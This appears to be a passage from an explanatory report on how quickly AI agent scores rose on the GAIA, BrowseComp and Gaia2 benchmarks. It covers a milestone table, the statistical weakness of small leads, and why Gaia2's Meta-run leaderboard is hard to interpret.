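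Meta gives no human score for Gaia2 to compare with the 92 percent that people scored on GAIA. It reports only that an average annotator can solve every task, but more slowly than any of the models, partly because people had to use Meta's own interface.

### How fast the scores rose

Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7 percent and GPT-5 at 42.1 in December 2025, but gives no scores by task type. The standard error of GPT-5's overall score is at least 0.7 points, so a lead of 1.6 is weak evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was better. Sonnet 4.5 was a clearer improvement on Claude 4 Sonnet, which had scored 37.8 percent with thinking turned on. Extra training also helped the open model DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 21.9 percent, while Nex-N1, a further-trained version, scored 29.5.

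| | GAIA | BrowseComp | Gaia2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at launch | 15% (Nov 2023) | About 50% (Apr 2025) | 42% (Sep 2025) |
| Above 50% | By Dec 2024 | Around launch | Not by Dec 2025 |
| Above 90% | By Apr 2026 | By July 2026 | – |

Scores on GAIA rose from 15 percent to 65 in about 13 months and passed 90 after another 16. Scores on BrowseComp rose from about 50 percent to over 90 in at most 15 months. So once systems could answer half of BrowseComp's harder search questions, they took no longer to pass 90 percent than they had on GAIA. The two rises mostly overlapped in time, and better general models probably drove both.

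Gaia2's slow progress is harder to interpret. GPT-5 was still first on Meta's leaderboard in June 2026, but Meta had submitted every entry, all in September 2025, so the unchanged ranking mostly reflects the lack of entries from other developers. If others do enter, their results will need to be interpreted cautiously, because entrants run the validation tasks themselves and report their own scores.

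*ARE* predicted that reinforcement learning would bring rapid gains on Gaia2, but that tasks involving deadlines or several agents would also need changes to how models work. Later models have probably improved on some of the task types. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, keeps working on other parts while it waits, and adjusts to new instructions without losing track of the original request. Gaia2's ambiguity and adaptability tasks test similar skills, but OpenAI's launch results don't include a Gaia2 score.
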